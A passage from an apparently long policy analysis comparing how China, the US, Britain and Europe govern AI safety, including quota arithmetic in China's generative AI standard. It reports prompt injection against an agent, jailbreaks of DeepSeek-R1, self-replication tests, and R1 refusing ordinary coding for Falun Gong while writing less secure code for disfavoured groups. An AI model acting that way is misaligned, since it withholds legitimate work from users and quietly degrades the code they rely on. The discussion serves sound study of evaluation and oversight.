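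### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its other named members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

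Trump tasked the Super Intelligence Force with ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which makes it a promoter of the industry. If it also reviews models, it will combine two functions that the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to keep separate. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew whether the role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

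Clayton has another potential conflict of interest. Under the June memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence must study foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The same official therefore judges how dangerous Chinese models are and leads the effort to keep American models ahead. An honest analyst could do both jobs, but foreign readers will have reason to discount the findings.

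For now, much of the checking is up to the companies. Leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, and by early December they had promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies will also set up a committee, due to meet by 31 January 2027, to judge whether they have kept to the accord. This arrangement keeps officials at some distance from the findings but gives the companies a large part in choosing who supervises them.

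Law enforcement is more centralised. In October the Justice Department set up its own AI task force, which serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open AI-related investigations and before they file charges or settle, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. This coordination prevents duplicated work, but it also means news of an inquiry into an AI company could reach officials who report directly to the president.

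### Britain's change of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government kept the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and added a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

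Bias can be a technical failure that a tester can measure without taking a political position. If software for detecting benefit fraud wrongly flags disabled people more often than others, the tester can count the errors, and the people affected lose money. Dropping bias therefore left a gap in technical safety, although other British regulators can still investigate it. Freedom of speech is much harder to test neutrally, because someone has to decide which answers a model should be free to give. A government institute that stays out of that question gives ministers one less opportunity to interfere.

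Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and that the new focus would protect citizens from people who would use AI against the country's institutions, democratic values and way of life. This is quite different from political security in the Chinese sense, because the institutions he meant include elections that could remove him. But the wording is loose enough that a minister could describe a hostile campaign against his party as an attack on institutions. If a minister asked the testers to measure such a campaign, the request would need scrutiny.

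The change in scope reflected the incumbent government's priorities. Ministers made it publicly, so voters and researchers could object. Ministers' control over the institute's results is less visible. The institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. Anyone can request its unpublished reports under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the Act exempts information when national security requires it, and a minister can certify that the exemption is needed. The requester may appeal to a tribunal.

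### The European exemptions

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly as a product, with duties that increase with the risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Protecting a ruling system is not one of its aims. But because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, Article 2(3) of the Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public agencies or private contractors.

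If a domestic intelligence service buys software that matches faces in a crowd to a list of terrorism suspects, and uses it only for that, the EU AI Act doesn't apply. The service therefore doesn't have to give the EU a risk assessment of the software or a record of its error rate. If the police later use the software to look for a pickpocket, its purpose is no longer exclusively national security, so the Act, including its strict limits on live face recognition by police, applies to that use.

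The intelligence service might instead put the organisers of anti-government protests on the list and call them a security threat. The software would still fall outside the Act as long as its purpose really was national security. A government that wanted to use AI to protect itself would therefore face the fewest safety rules in national security, where its tools are most powerful. Human rights law and review by constitutional courts still apply, and a judge can reject a false claim of national security, but only after somebody learns about the software.

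The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with a wider membership, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2) of this Framework Convention, states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must comply with international law and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. The AI Act has no such condition. A secret program against a lawful opposition party would fail it, but would again be hard to detect, because the state running the program also decides what to report about it.

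Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also lets member states withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to the essential interests of their security. This is reasonable for the design of a missile guidance system, but a government could also try to invoke the article to withhold the results of a failed test of face-matching software.

### Control without a political aim

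A government can leave regime protection out of its framework and still fully control what the public learns from its tests. The American order is the clearest example. The NSA director, who answers to the president through the defence secretary, designates models on the basis of classified tests. The order doesn't require anyone to release the results, so the government could withhold any that embarrassed the administration or a favoured company, without altering them. The developer could publish its own tests, but outsiders couldn't compare them with the government's.

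| | China | United States | United Kingdom | EU and Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is protecting the ruling system a named aim? | Yes, as the foundation of national security | No | No, though ministers speak of protecting democratic institutions | No, and the Framework Convention requires respect for democratic processes |
| Where does AI safety sit? | In cybersecurity law and standards, under the overall national security concept | With the NSA for advanced cyber tests, and with CAISI in the Commerce Department for other voluntary testing | In the technology department, with a security remit | In product regulation and a human rights treaty |
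| What is exempt from safety rules? | Generative AI not offered to the public, under the 2023 rules; military networks have separate rules | The order creates no mandatory test, so any developer may decline | No general AI safety statute exists from which to exempt anything | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Who may withhold results? | Party and state bodies, under secrecy law | The NSA and other agencies, with White House review of test methods for national security AI | Ministers, subject to appeal when someone requests the information | Each national government, for information it considers essential to its security |

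## How political aims enter a technical standard

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Much of it resembles ordinary product regulation in any country. It tells companies to keep backups, check their models for backdoors, and give users an easy way to stop the company training on their conversations. The political part is a list of risks in an appendix and the rules on how many test questions a company must write about each risk and how many its model may fail. The full text is in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

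### What the 31 risks protect

The appendix sorts 31 risks into five groups. The first lists eight violations of "socialist core values", starting with subversion. The second lists nine kinds of discrimination, and the third lists five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets. The fourth lists seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy. The last contains inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones, which matter most when a service gives medical information or controls machinery.

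One way to code the list is by what each entry protects. The table below codes an entry as political if it protects the state, its system of rule or its image, and as ordinary protection if it protects people or businesses. An entry is a severe technical hazard if it names weapons of mass destruction, malware or loss of control over AI. It is doubtful if its wording could cover either political or ordinary protection.

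| Group in the appendix | Political | Doubtful | Ordinary protection | Severe technical hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Commercial violations | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Other people's rights | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 25 | 0 |

The three political entries are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or damage to national unity and social stability. The doubtful ones are terrorism and extremism, "false and harmful information", and a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. Every government wants to keep chatbots from promoting terrorism, so whether that entry is political depends on what officials count as terrorism. China Media Project found a set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped to draft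 the standard, in which academic research or public artwork could be a form of terrorism and extremism, and advocating human rights could be a threat to state power. The questions show how one of the drafters interpreted the standard, but they are not part of it and don't settle how the CAC interprets it.

How to classify the entries on bad answers is also debatable. One covers content at odds with "mainstream perception", which could include unorthodox political views. Wrong answers could also kill people if the system controls machinery. These entries count as ordinary here because they describe poor quality in general, not a particular catastrophe.

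Between three and six of the 31 entries are political, or eight counting everything under the "socialist core values" heading. Most of the list is ordinary protection. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) gives examples of content objectionable to the Party, and even these include defamation and copyright infringement, which most other governments also object to.

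Researchers have also adopted the standard's categories. CNSafe, a set of test questions in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), has five dimensions that match the standard's five groups, and both list socialist core values first. An overall "safety" score on such a test combines a model's political conformity with its respect for privacy.

### Data limits, keywords and refusals

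The standard affects a model before anyone tests it. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must check a random sample. The company may not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it falls under any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The company repeats the check after collection.

A source can be an entire website. Suppose a company samples 1,000 articles from a foreign newspaper and finds that 60 of them, or 6%, support independence for Taiwan or call for an end to one-party rule. The company then has to exclude the whole newspaper, including its medical and weather coverage. Pornography or breaches of privacy could exclude a website in the same way.

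The company then filters the data it has kept. In the final assessment, a person checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% of that sample must be clean.

For filtering and testing, the company builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. Each entry under socialist core values needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. The standard sets no minimum for privacy, defamation or trade secrets. There may be a technical reason, since a keyword can identify a banned slogan more easily than a trade secret.

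The main bank of test questions must hold at least 2,000, including at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the topics of at least 870 questions. Questions on the three political entries could make up from 7.5% to 51% of a 2,000-question bank.

Another test measures when a model refuses to answer. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 500 that it should answer. A tester draws at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

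The questions to be answered include some on China's system, beliefs, national image, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a general-purpose chatbot therefore has to discuss these subjects without saying anything that would count as a violation in the main test.

China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes, a subject the sample questions link to undermining national unity. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and said the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's culture. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also promoted the government's work. One question can't show that the testing rules caused these answers, and companies evidently still differ in how they handle such subjects.

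### What a model can fail and still pass

For the main test, a tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and the model passes if at least 90% of its answers are free of all 31 risks. If the questions were spread evenly over the risks, a model could fail every question on three of them, about 97 of 1,000, and still pass. In practice the draw reflects the make-up of the bank, which can allow a model to fail every question on even more risks.

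Suppose a company's question bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on each of the three political entries. A draw of 1,000 will include about 75 political questions. A chatbot that fails all 75 and gets everything else right scores 92.5% and passes.

However, that chatbot would fail the refusal test. If the company writes 500 questions that should be refused, including the minimum of 20 on each political entry, a draw of 300 will contain about 36 political questions. If the chatbot answers those 36 and refuses the other 264, its refusal rate is 88%, below the required 95%.

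Suppose that another company's chatbot gives the political answers the Party wants but also gives working instructions for chemical weapons. No entry in the standard mentions these weapons. The company might list its weapons questions under "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", which requires 20 questions in the main bank and none in the refusal bank. About ten of the 20 would appear in the main test. The chatbot could fail all ten and still score 99% on that test, and the refusal test might contain no weapons questions.

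If the company listed its weapons questions under terrorism instead, the chatbot would fail about 25 questions in the main test and 12 in the refusal test, and would usually still pass both. A chatbot that failed only the questions on subversion would usually pass too, because the minimum quotas are the same. But a chatbot that speaks freely about politics would probably fail on more than one political entry, because an honest answer about Taiwan may count as both separatism and harm to the national image. At the minimum quotas, the tests are therefore better at detecting a chatbot that speaks freely about politics than one that fails only on weapons.

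The regulator has reportedly asked for much more than the minimums. According to a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If a tester drew 300 questions from such a set, about 150 would be political, and the model could answer no more than 15 of the 300. The reported figures came from unnamed people familiar with the process and predate the final standard, so current practice may differ.

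### How the results reach the regulator

GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its name indicates. When the draft appeared, Geopolitechs explained that companies could choose whether to comply (*What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024). But the CAC filing that the standard supports is compulsory for public chatbots.

The standard's predecessor, TC260-003, sets out the procedure more clearly. TC260 released this technical document in February 2024, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) has the text. A company that files a service must submit a safety assessment, which it can carry out itself or commission from a third party. The company must report, with supporting evidence, whether the service conforms to each provision. Where it doesn't, the company must explain why and set out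 either an equally effective alternative or a plan to meet the requirement. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report, so the chatbot's political test results carry senior managers' signatures.

Besides using the company's report, CAC officials were testing models themselves with questions on sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024). A company that filled its own question bank with easy questions could still fail the officials' tests.

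Scholars disagree on whether China's registration process for generative AI amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing. Both may be describing part of the system, which has more than one track. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, and regulators had registered another 435 applications or functions, according to CAC figures reported by MLex. Those figures count only successes, so they don't show how often the CAC turned companies away.

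A *Wall Street Journal* article, reposted on Slashdot as *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, said chatbots must pass an ideological test before public release. The rules it described were formalised in November 2025. This fairly describes what a large developer faces, although the standard is formally only a recommendation.

### A lost warning about severe risks

The general provisions of TC260-003 told companies to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. Companies were to be cautious about systems that might be able to deceive humans or copy or modify themselves, and to focus on the risk of people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

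Less than three months later, the draft national standard of May 2024 replaced that warning with an overview that covered cybersecurity, data security and personal information but none of those severe risks. The final standard has neither the warning nor the overview. But all 31 entries in the risk list appear in all three versions.

The reason for the deletion isn't known. It may have been editorial, because a tester can't mark "pay close attention" as pass or fail, and TC260-003 had no test questions or thresholds for these dangers. The practical loss was therefore small. But the drafters could have turned the warning into a test, for example by requiring 50 questions on chemical weapons, as they did for incitement to subversion. They did not drop technical security in general, since the final standard added a requirement to inspect models regularly for backdoors.

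GB/T 45654-2025 omits severe risks, but the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 includes them. Sheehan and Singer report that the framework recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. They consider control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, but expect China to turn the framework into standards and regulation faster than the United States would. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. If that standard sets tests for weapons and loss of control, the omission from GB/T 45654-2025 will matter much less.

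### Who wrote the standard and who could read it

The final standard lists 41 drafting organisations, of which 23 are companies and the rest are universities, research institutes and state bodies. DeepSeek, MiniMax and other developers are on the list, so they helped write a test that their own chatbots have to pass. According to China Media Project, ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese AI safety pledge of December 2024 had input into the standard.

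The political categories probably didn't originate with the engineers, though the list doesn't show who wrote each entry. TC260-003 took its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from an existing regulation on online content, which names 11 illegal types and nine unhealthy ones. A drafter could therefore bring the government's censorship rules into an AI test by citing them, much as an engineer cites an existing electrical code. The remaining decisions, such as how large a sample to take and what error rate to allow, are technical, and a competent statistician could make them without holding any view about one-party rule.

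The Chinese authorities issued the standard on 25 April 2025 and uploaded the text on 30 June, four months before it took effect. The standard refers readers to two companion standards, on training data and data labelling, which the authorities also finalised that April. By 19 December, CSET (2025) had not found a public copy of either. It described frequent delays of months in publishing the full text of new generative AI standards as a step backward in transparency.

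The delay is weak evidence of political concealment, since drafts of both companion standards had been public since April 2024. But an outsider needs the final text to tell whether a political requirement was added or a technical one removed. For example, comparing the three versions of the main standard shows that a warning about weapons was dropped.

### American deletions and purchasing rules

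In the United States, political choices have affected AI safety guidance mainly through what officials leave out. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, an American research institute, attended the November 2023 workshop where NIST began setting up the US AI Safety Institute. One proposed working group was on society and technology. Oduro asked NIST to address civil society's concerns, including bias and discrimination, in all the groups. She recalls in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) that NIST did not do this and turned the society group into one on safety and security.

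That workshop took place under President Biden, and Oduro thinks NIST often paid too little attention to bias even under his executive order on AI. She is an advocate describing a decision that went against her, and a working group can change its name for practical reasons. Still, her account makes it harder to attribute the narrowing of American safety work to one president.

In 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for deletions from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing the harms of AI. A separate order against "woke AI" dealt with federal procurement. Deleting a subject narrows the framework's scope. A company can still test for that subject, but it loses an official reference point for doing so, and customers can no longer cite NIST's guidance when they ask for the test.

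A purchasing rule about a model's politics, such as the clause on ideological bias in the June 2026 memorandum, has more in common with the Chinese standard, because someone has to decide which answers are politically unacceptable. An official might reject a chatbot for saying that the president's tax cut hurt the poor and call that a test of neutrality, but the test would reward agreement with the government.

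China's entry on subversion is meant to keep the Party in power permanently, whereas the American measures reflect one administration's view of which subjects deserve attention and which answers are slanted. The next president can reverse those priorities. The American measures would become a way to keep a government in power if officials used the purchasing rules to penalize models for giving accurate information about how to vote it out.

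The measures also differ in legal force and reach. NIST's framework is guidance, and no developer needs NIST's approval to launch a chatbot. A procurement rule binds companies that want to sell to the government. The rule can also affect other customers if a developer prefers to maintain one model for everyone, but the developer can give up the government's business. In China, a company that won't take the political test can't legally offer its chatbot to the public.

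American companies can also challenge the government in court. Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk concerned a different measure, but they show a developer can publicly contest a federal purchasing decision and win at least some of the argument.

Chinese companies also have influence, mostly over commercial burdens. TC260-003 required companies building on another firm's foundation model to use one already filed with the regulator, which would have ruled out American open models such as Llama 3. The draft national standard dropped this requirement after objections from industry and experts, according to Geopolitechs. The draft also let companies decide how many improper questions a user could ask before they suspended the service, whereas TC260-003 had set the limit at three in a row or five in a day. Public comment on the draft closed on 22 July 2024, and the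 final version kept all eight entries under socialist core values.

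## Whether technical safety can be separated from political content

Some Chinese institutions test chatbots both for remarks that harm the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. A foreign regulator may have no use for the political results and still want to rely on the chemical ones. According to the separability thesis it can, because a state can censor its chatbots and still test them honestly for danger. The thesis rests on four premises:

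1. Testers can measure severe hazards without asking political questions.
2. The staff and procedures that enforce political rules don't distort the hazard tests.
3. Training a model to comply politically leaves its other behaviour unchanged.
4. A government will let a hazard finding stand even when it is embarrassing.

Most of the evidence is about China, but the premises matter as much for an American agency that buys models under a rule against ideological bias.

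### Hazard tests without politics

Chinese researchers already run hazard tests that don't involve political opinions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a report on the severe risks of current models in July 2025. It covered seven areas, from hacking to self-replication, and the laboratory has since updated five of them. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 models. Eight came from Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, and five from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

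In one hacking test, a model in an isolated computer system has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. The result doesn't depend on what the model would say about one-party rule. The models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty, but they consistently failed tasks that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They also typically couldn't recover from their own errors. The self-replication test is just as unpolitical. A model has to set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision.

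*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites Inspect, the software that UK AISI publishes for running evaluations.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety in China, carried out the biological and chemical tests for that edition. It also runs a monitoring platform, which *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*. Some of the rise may be due to a change of method,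 since Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July.

Government-linked institutes in Beijing have also produced tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents frontier-risk evaluations from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Official guidance can also contain little or no explicit political content. In May 2026 TC260, the committee behind the generative AI standard, published TC260-005, a set of ethical safety guidelines for companies, regulators and testers. *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists nine principles, including respect for life, protection of privacy and human control over AI. This official summary mentions neither subversion nor socialist values. However, one principle calls for preventing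 illegal activities, and because Chinese law makes some political speech illegal, an official could use that principle to bring political content back in. TC260-005 also states principles without setting test questions or a pass mark.

Persuasion is harder to separate from politics. The Shanghai team measured how far models could shift the opinions of people and other models in conversation, and such a test needs a topic. Researchers can choose harmless topics, but governments worry most about political persuasion.

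Political censorship can make a model look safer, as *InfoOps Bench* (2026) shows. The benchmark measures whether models will help with information operations, which are campaigns to mislead the public. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. To find out why, the researchers tested models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. They concluded that censorship explained part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models, which were avoiding the subject of China as well as detecting manipulation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied on 83% of the claims critical of China and only 70% of the benign ones, so its caution was not specific to China.

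Technical safety can be separated from political content in tests for hacking, weapons and self-replication, where a tester can define success technically. The separation fails for influence operations, because a tester has to decide which political claims are misleading, and a Chinese state institution can hardly contradict the Party about that.

### Censorship staff and procedures

Much less is known about whether political work distorts the hazard tests done alongside it. One could compare the hazard test results of institutions with and without political duties on the same models, but no such comparison seems to exist.

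In a small but encouraging case from March 2026, CNCERT, China's internet emergency response centre, published an ordinary engineering warning about software in which the Ministry of State Security also took an interest. The software was OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. CNCERT warned about malicious plugins and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into leaking data. A week later, the ministry issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that warned of OpenClaw's potential to spread misinformation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The flaws CNCERT described did not embarrass any ministry, however, so nobody had much reason to interfere with its warning.

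Censorship might also weaken other safeguards by taking up developers' time, since a Chinese company has to keep revising its keywords and test questions. Early in 2025 the American technology company Cisco found that DeepSeek-R1 failed to filter requests concerning cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, according to the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025). The model already refused many political questions, so DeepSeek's success with political filtering had not carried over to these requests. Cisco used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, so its result is weak evidence of how the model responds to ordinary users. It also doesn't show that censorship took effort away from weapons safeguards, which DeepSeek may not have made a priority.

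Some people see China's censorship system as an advantage for AI safety. China already has a compulsory filing procedure and officials experienced in testing models, so it could introduce weapons-related tests of models by adding one entry to the standard's appendix. The United States has no such procedure to extend.

This procedure would work well for dangerous knowledge, because a question bank can show whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. But testing whether an AI agent can break into a hospital's network requires a realistic network to attack. The Shanghai laboratory's latest hacking tests use 32 such environments. A refusal rate is also poor evidence about a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it to stop refusing. And the procedure would miss dangerous models that haven't been released, because the filing rules exempt them. Sheehan and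 Singer think China is betting on standards and evaluations as a light form of regulation, but that it is behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

Political content distorts safety tests most clearly in the scoring. Suppose a test has 50 questions on sensitive politics and 50 requests for malware, and every refusal counts as safe. One model refuses all the political questions and 20 of the malware requests, so it scores 70%. Another refuses 10 political questions and 45 malware requests, so it scores 55%, even though it is less willing to write malware. Testers can prevent this by publishing the two results separately.

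The premise that technical safety can be separated from political content fails wherever testers combine political and technical results into one score. It is untested whether staff can separate the two in their own judgement.

### How Chinese and Western models handle sensitive subjects

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a preprint, suggests a way to tell political refusals from safety refusals. It screened 46 models from 28 developers with 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 32 matched prompts for comparison. Behaviour specific to the sensitive subjects was concentrated in Chinese models.

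The test questions also ranged in wording from neutral to extreme. Chinese models refused even the neutral "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", and more extreme wording made no difference. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more likely to refuse as the wording became more extreme. A tester can therefore keep the topic fixed and vary how extreme the wording is. If the refusal rate doesn't change, the model is probably reacting to the topic, and its refusals shouldn't count towards a safety score.

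These samples are small. One changed answer moves a rate by about three percentage points with 32 prompts and, according to the preprint, by 12.5 points with eight.

The language of the question also affects how models answer, though findings differ on which language produces worse answers. In *Detection Is Cheap*, six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same things in Chinese. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the reverse on Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models did worse in English. The studies used different questions and scoring, so both results could be right.

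In Ko's study, 15 of 17 models changed their political stance depending on the language, and several Western models did worse in Chinese. Ko suspects that these models absorbed a political slant from Chinese-language training data. If so, a model can repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions even though its developer never trained it to, and American testers also have reason to check for this.

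### CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek-R1

Political training would be a technical safety problem if it made a model worse at something unrelated to politics. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported such an effect in November 2025.

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks. The model's standing instructions described it as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added irrelevant details such as "for a cybersecurity company" or "based in Taiwan". They tried 121 combinations of these details and sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. They ran the downloadable version of R1 directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. Another language model graded the security of the code in each answer from 1 to 5. A person graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the automatic grader was 91% accurate at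 identifying vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no added details. That rate is respectable compared with the 16% Lawfare reports for a Western open model. When R1's instructions said it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. This is about 43% above the baseline, though CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

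The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination produced 250 answers (50 tasks sent five times each), so 27.2% is 68 insecure answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, it had 47 or 48 insecure ones, about 20 fewer. With some 120 combinations to compare with the baseline, about six would look significant at the usual 5% threshold by chance alone, and CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for this. But the effects it names involve subjects that the Party is known to dislike, which would be a strange pattern to get by chance.

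The automatic grader could be another source of error. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference, but the grader may have created one by marking code more harshly when it mentioned Uyghurs. The 85 human checks, spread over so many combinations, are too few to rule that out.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. The app had a signup form and an administrator's page but no check on who was using it, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The website R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

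Another team tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's main result and failed. The user gersonkroiz described the attempt on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong (*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*), adding that the failure may be an artefact of the team's approach. A commenter discussing the data noted that R1 seemed to write insecure code about 85% of the time even without trigger words. A baseline that high suggests that the team's grader was much stricter than CrowdStrike's. It also leaves little room for the rate to rise, so the failed attempt is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding.

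Even if the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training on something narrow changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Party line may have taught it to associate words like "Falun Gong" with bad things generally, including bad code. Work by Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai laboratory makes this more plausible. They found that contaminating as little as 1% to 5% of a model's data caused dishonesty in other areas. But their contaminated data was not political training, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

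Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* also reports that CrowdStrike's tests found nearly twice as many flaws in code for a supposed Islamic State computer system. This result fits the political explanation badly, because hardly any government approves of Islamic State. R1 may write worse code for any group that its training data portrays as bad, and Chinese political training may only add more groups.

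*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) isolated a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a pattern of internal activity, in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. It measured how turning the feature up and down affected censorship in the models' answers to 30 political questions. Repeating CrowdStrike's coding tasks with the feature turned down could help settle whether political training made the code for Tibet less secure. If that code became as secure as the rest, political training would be the likely cause.

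CrowdStrike found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. This result doesn't depend on an automatic judgement of code quality. In some of the refusals, R1 had already drafted a detailed technical plan. Writing a web page for a religious group is an ordinary task, so political compliance has affected more than R1's political answers.

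A cut-off in an AI agent's answer on a politically sensitive subject can look like a malfunction. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, describes a run in which an agent's answer broke off while it was summarising research on DeepSeek's censorship. The log showed only the message "An unknown error occurred", and an operator who saw nothing else would look for a software fault.

Strictly speaking, then, the premise that political training leaves other behaviour unchanged is false for DeepSeek-R1. No one has confirmed that such training also makes the code a model writes less secure, or tested whether it weakens the model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Both questions are also open for American models that developers adjust to satisfy a rule on ideological bias.

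CrowdStrike's finding also complicates the case for keeping politics out of hazard tests. A test that never mentioned Tibet or Falun Gong could not have detected the effect. A thorough tester would include such words in some coding tasks, but an institute that answers to the Chinese government might find it difficult to run that test and even harder to publish the results.

### The dispute over convergence

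The dispute over whether Chinese officials want technically sound hazard tests is part of a wider one about how far Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging.

Sheehan and Singer see growing overlap on severe risks, noting that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns about weapons and proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They think the framework is mainly for Chinese readers rather than diplomacy aimed at foreigners. The authorities released it during China's Cybersecurity Week instead of at the United Nations General Assembly the following week, and the first version had already led to domestic standards.

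Alex Colville responded to earlier claims of this kind in an article for China Media Project, published shortly before Framework 2.0. Singer had called the safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024 evidence of "a surprising consensus" with developers elsewhere. Colville replied that the Party puts political security first and that the same people work on both technical and political safety. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer also contributed to the generative AI standard. Zhipu sends representatives to international safety meetings, but its chatbot told Colville there was "no such thing" as a democratisation process in Taiwan.

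In these examples, concern about catastrophes coexists with censorship in the same institutions, but that doesn't show the concern is insincere. Colville argues, more fundamentally, that helping authoritarian governments shape public opinion is itself one of the catastrophic risks of AI. If he is right, China's political tests are part of the danger, and a foreign regulator can't treat them as a harmless local addition. The regulator could accept that and still use a Chinese result about self-replication.

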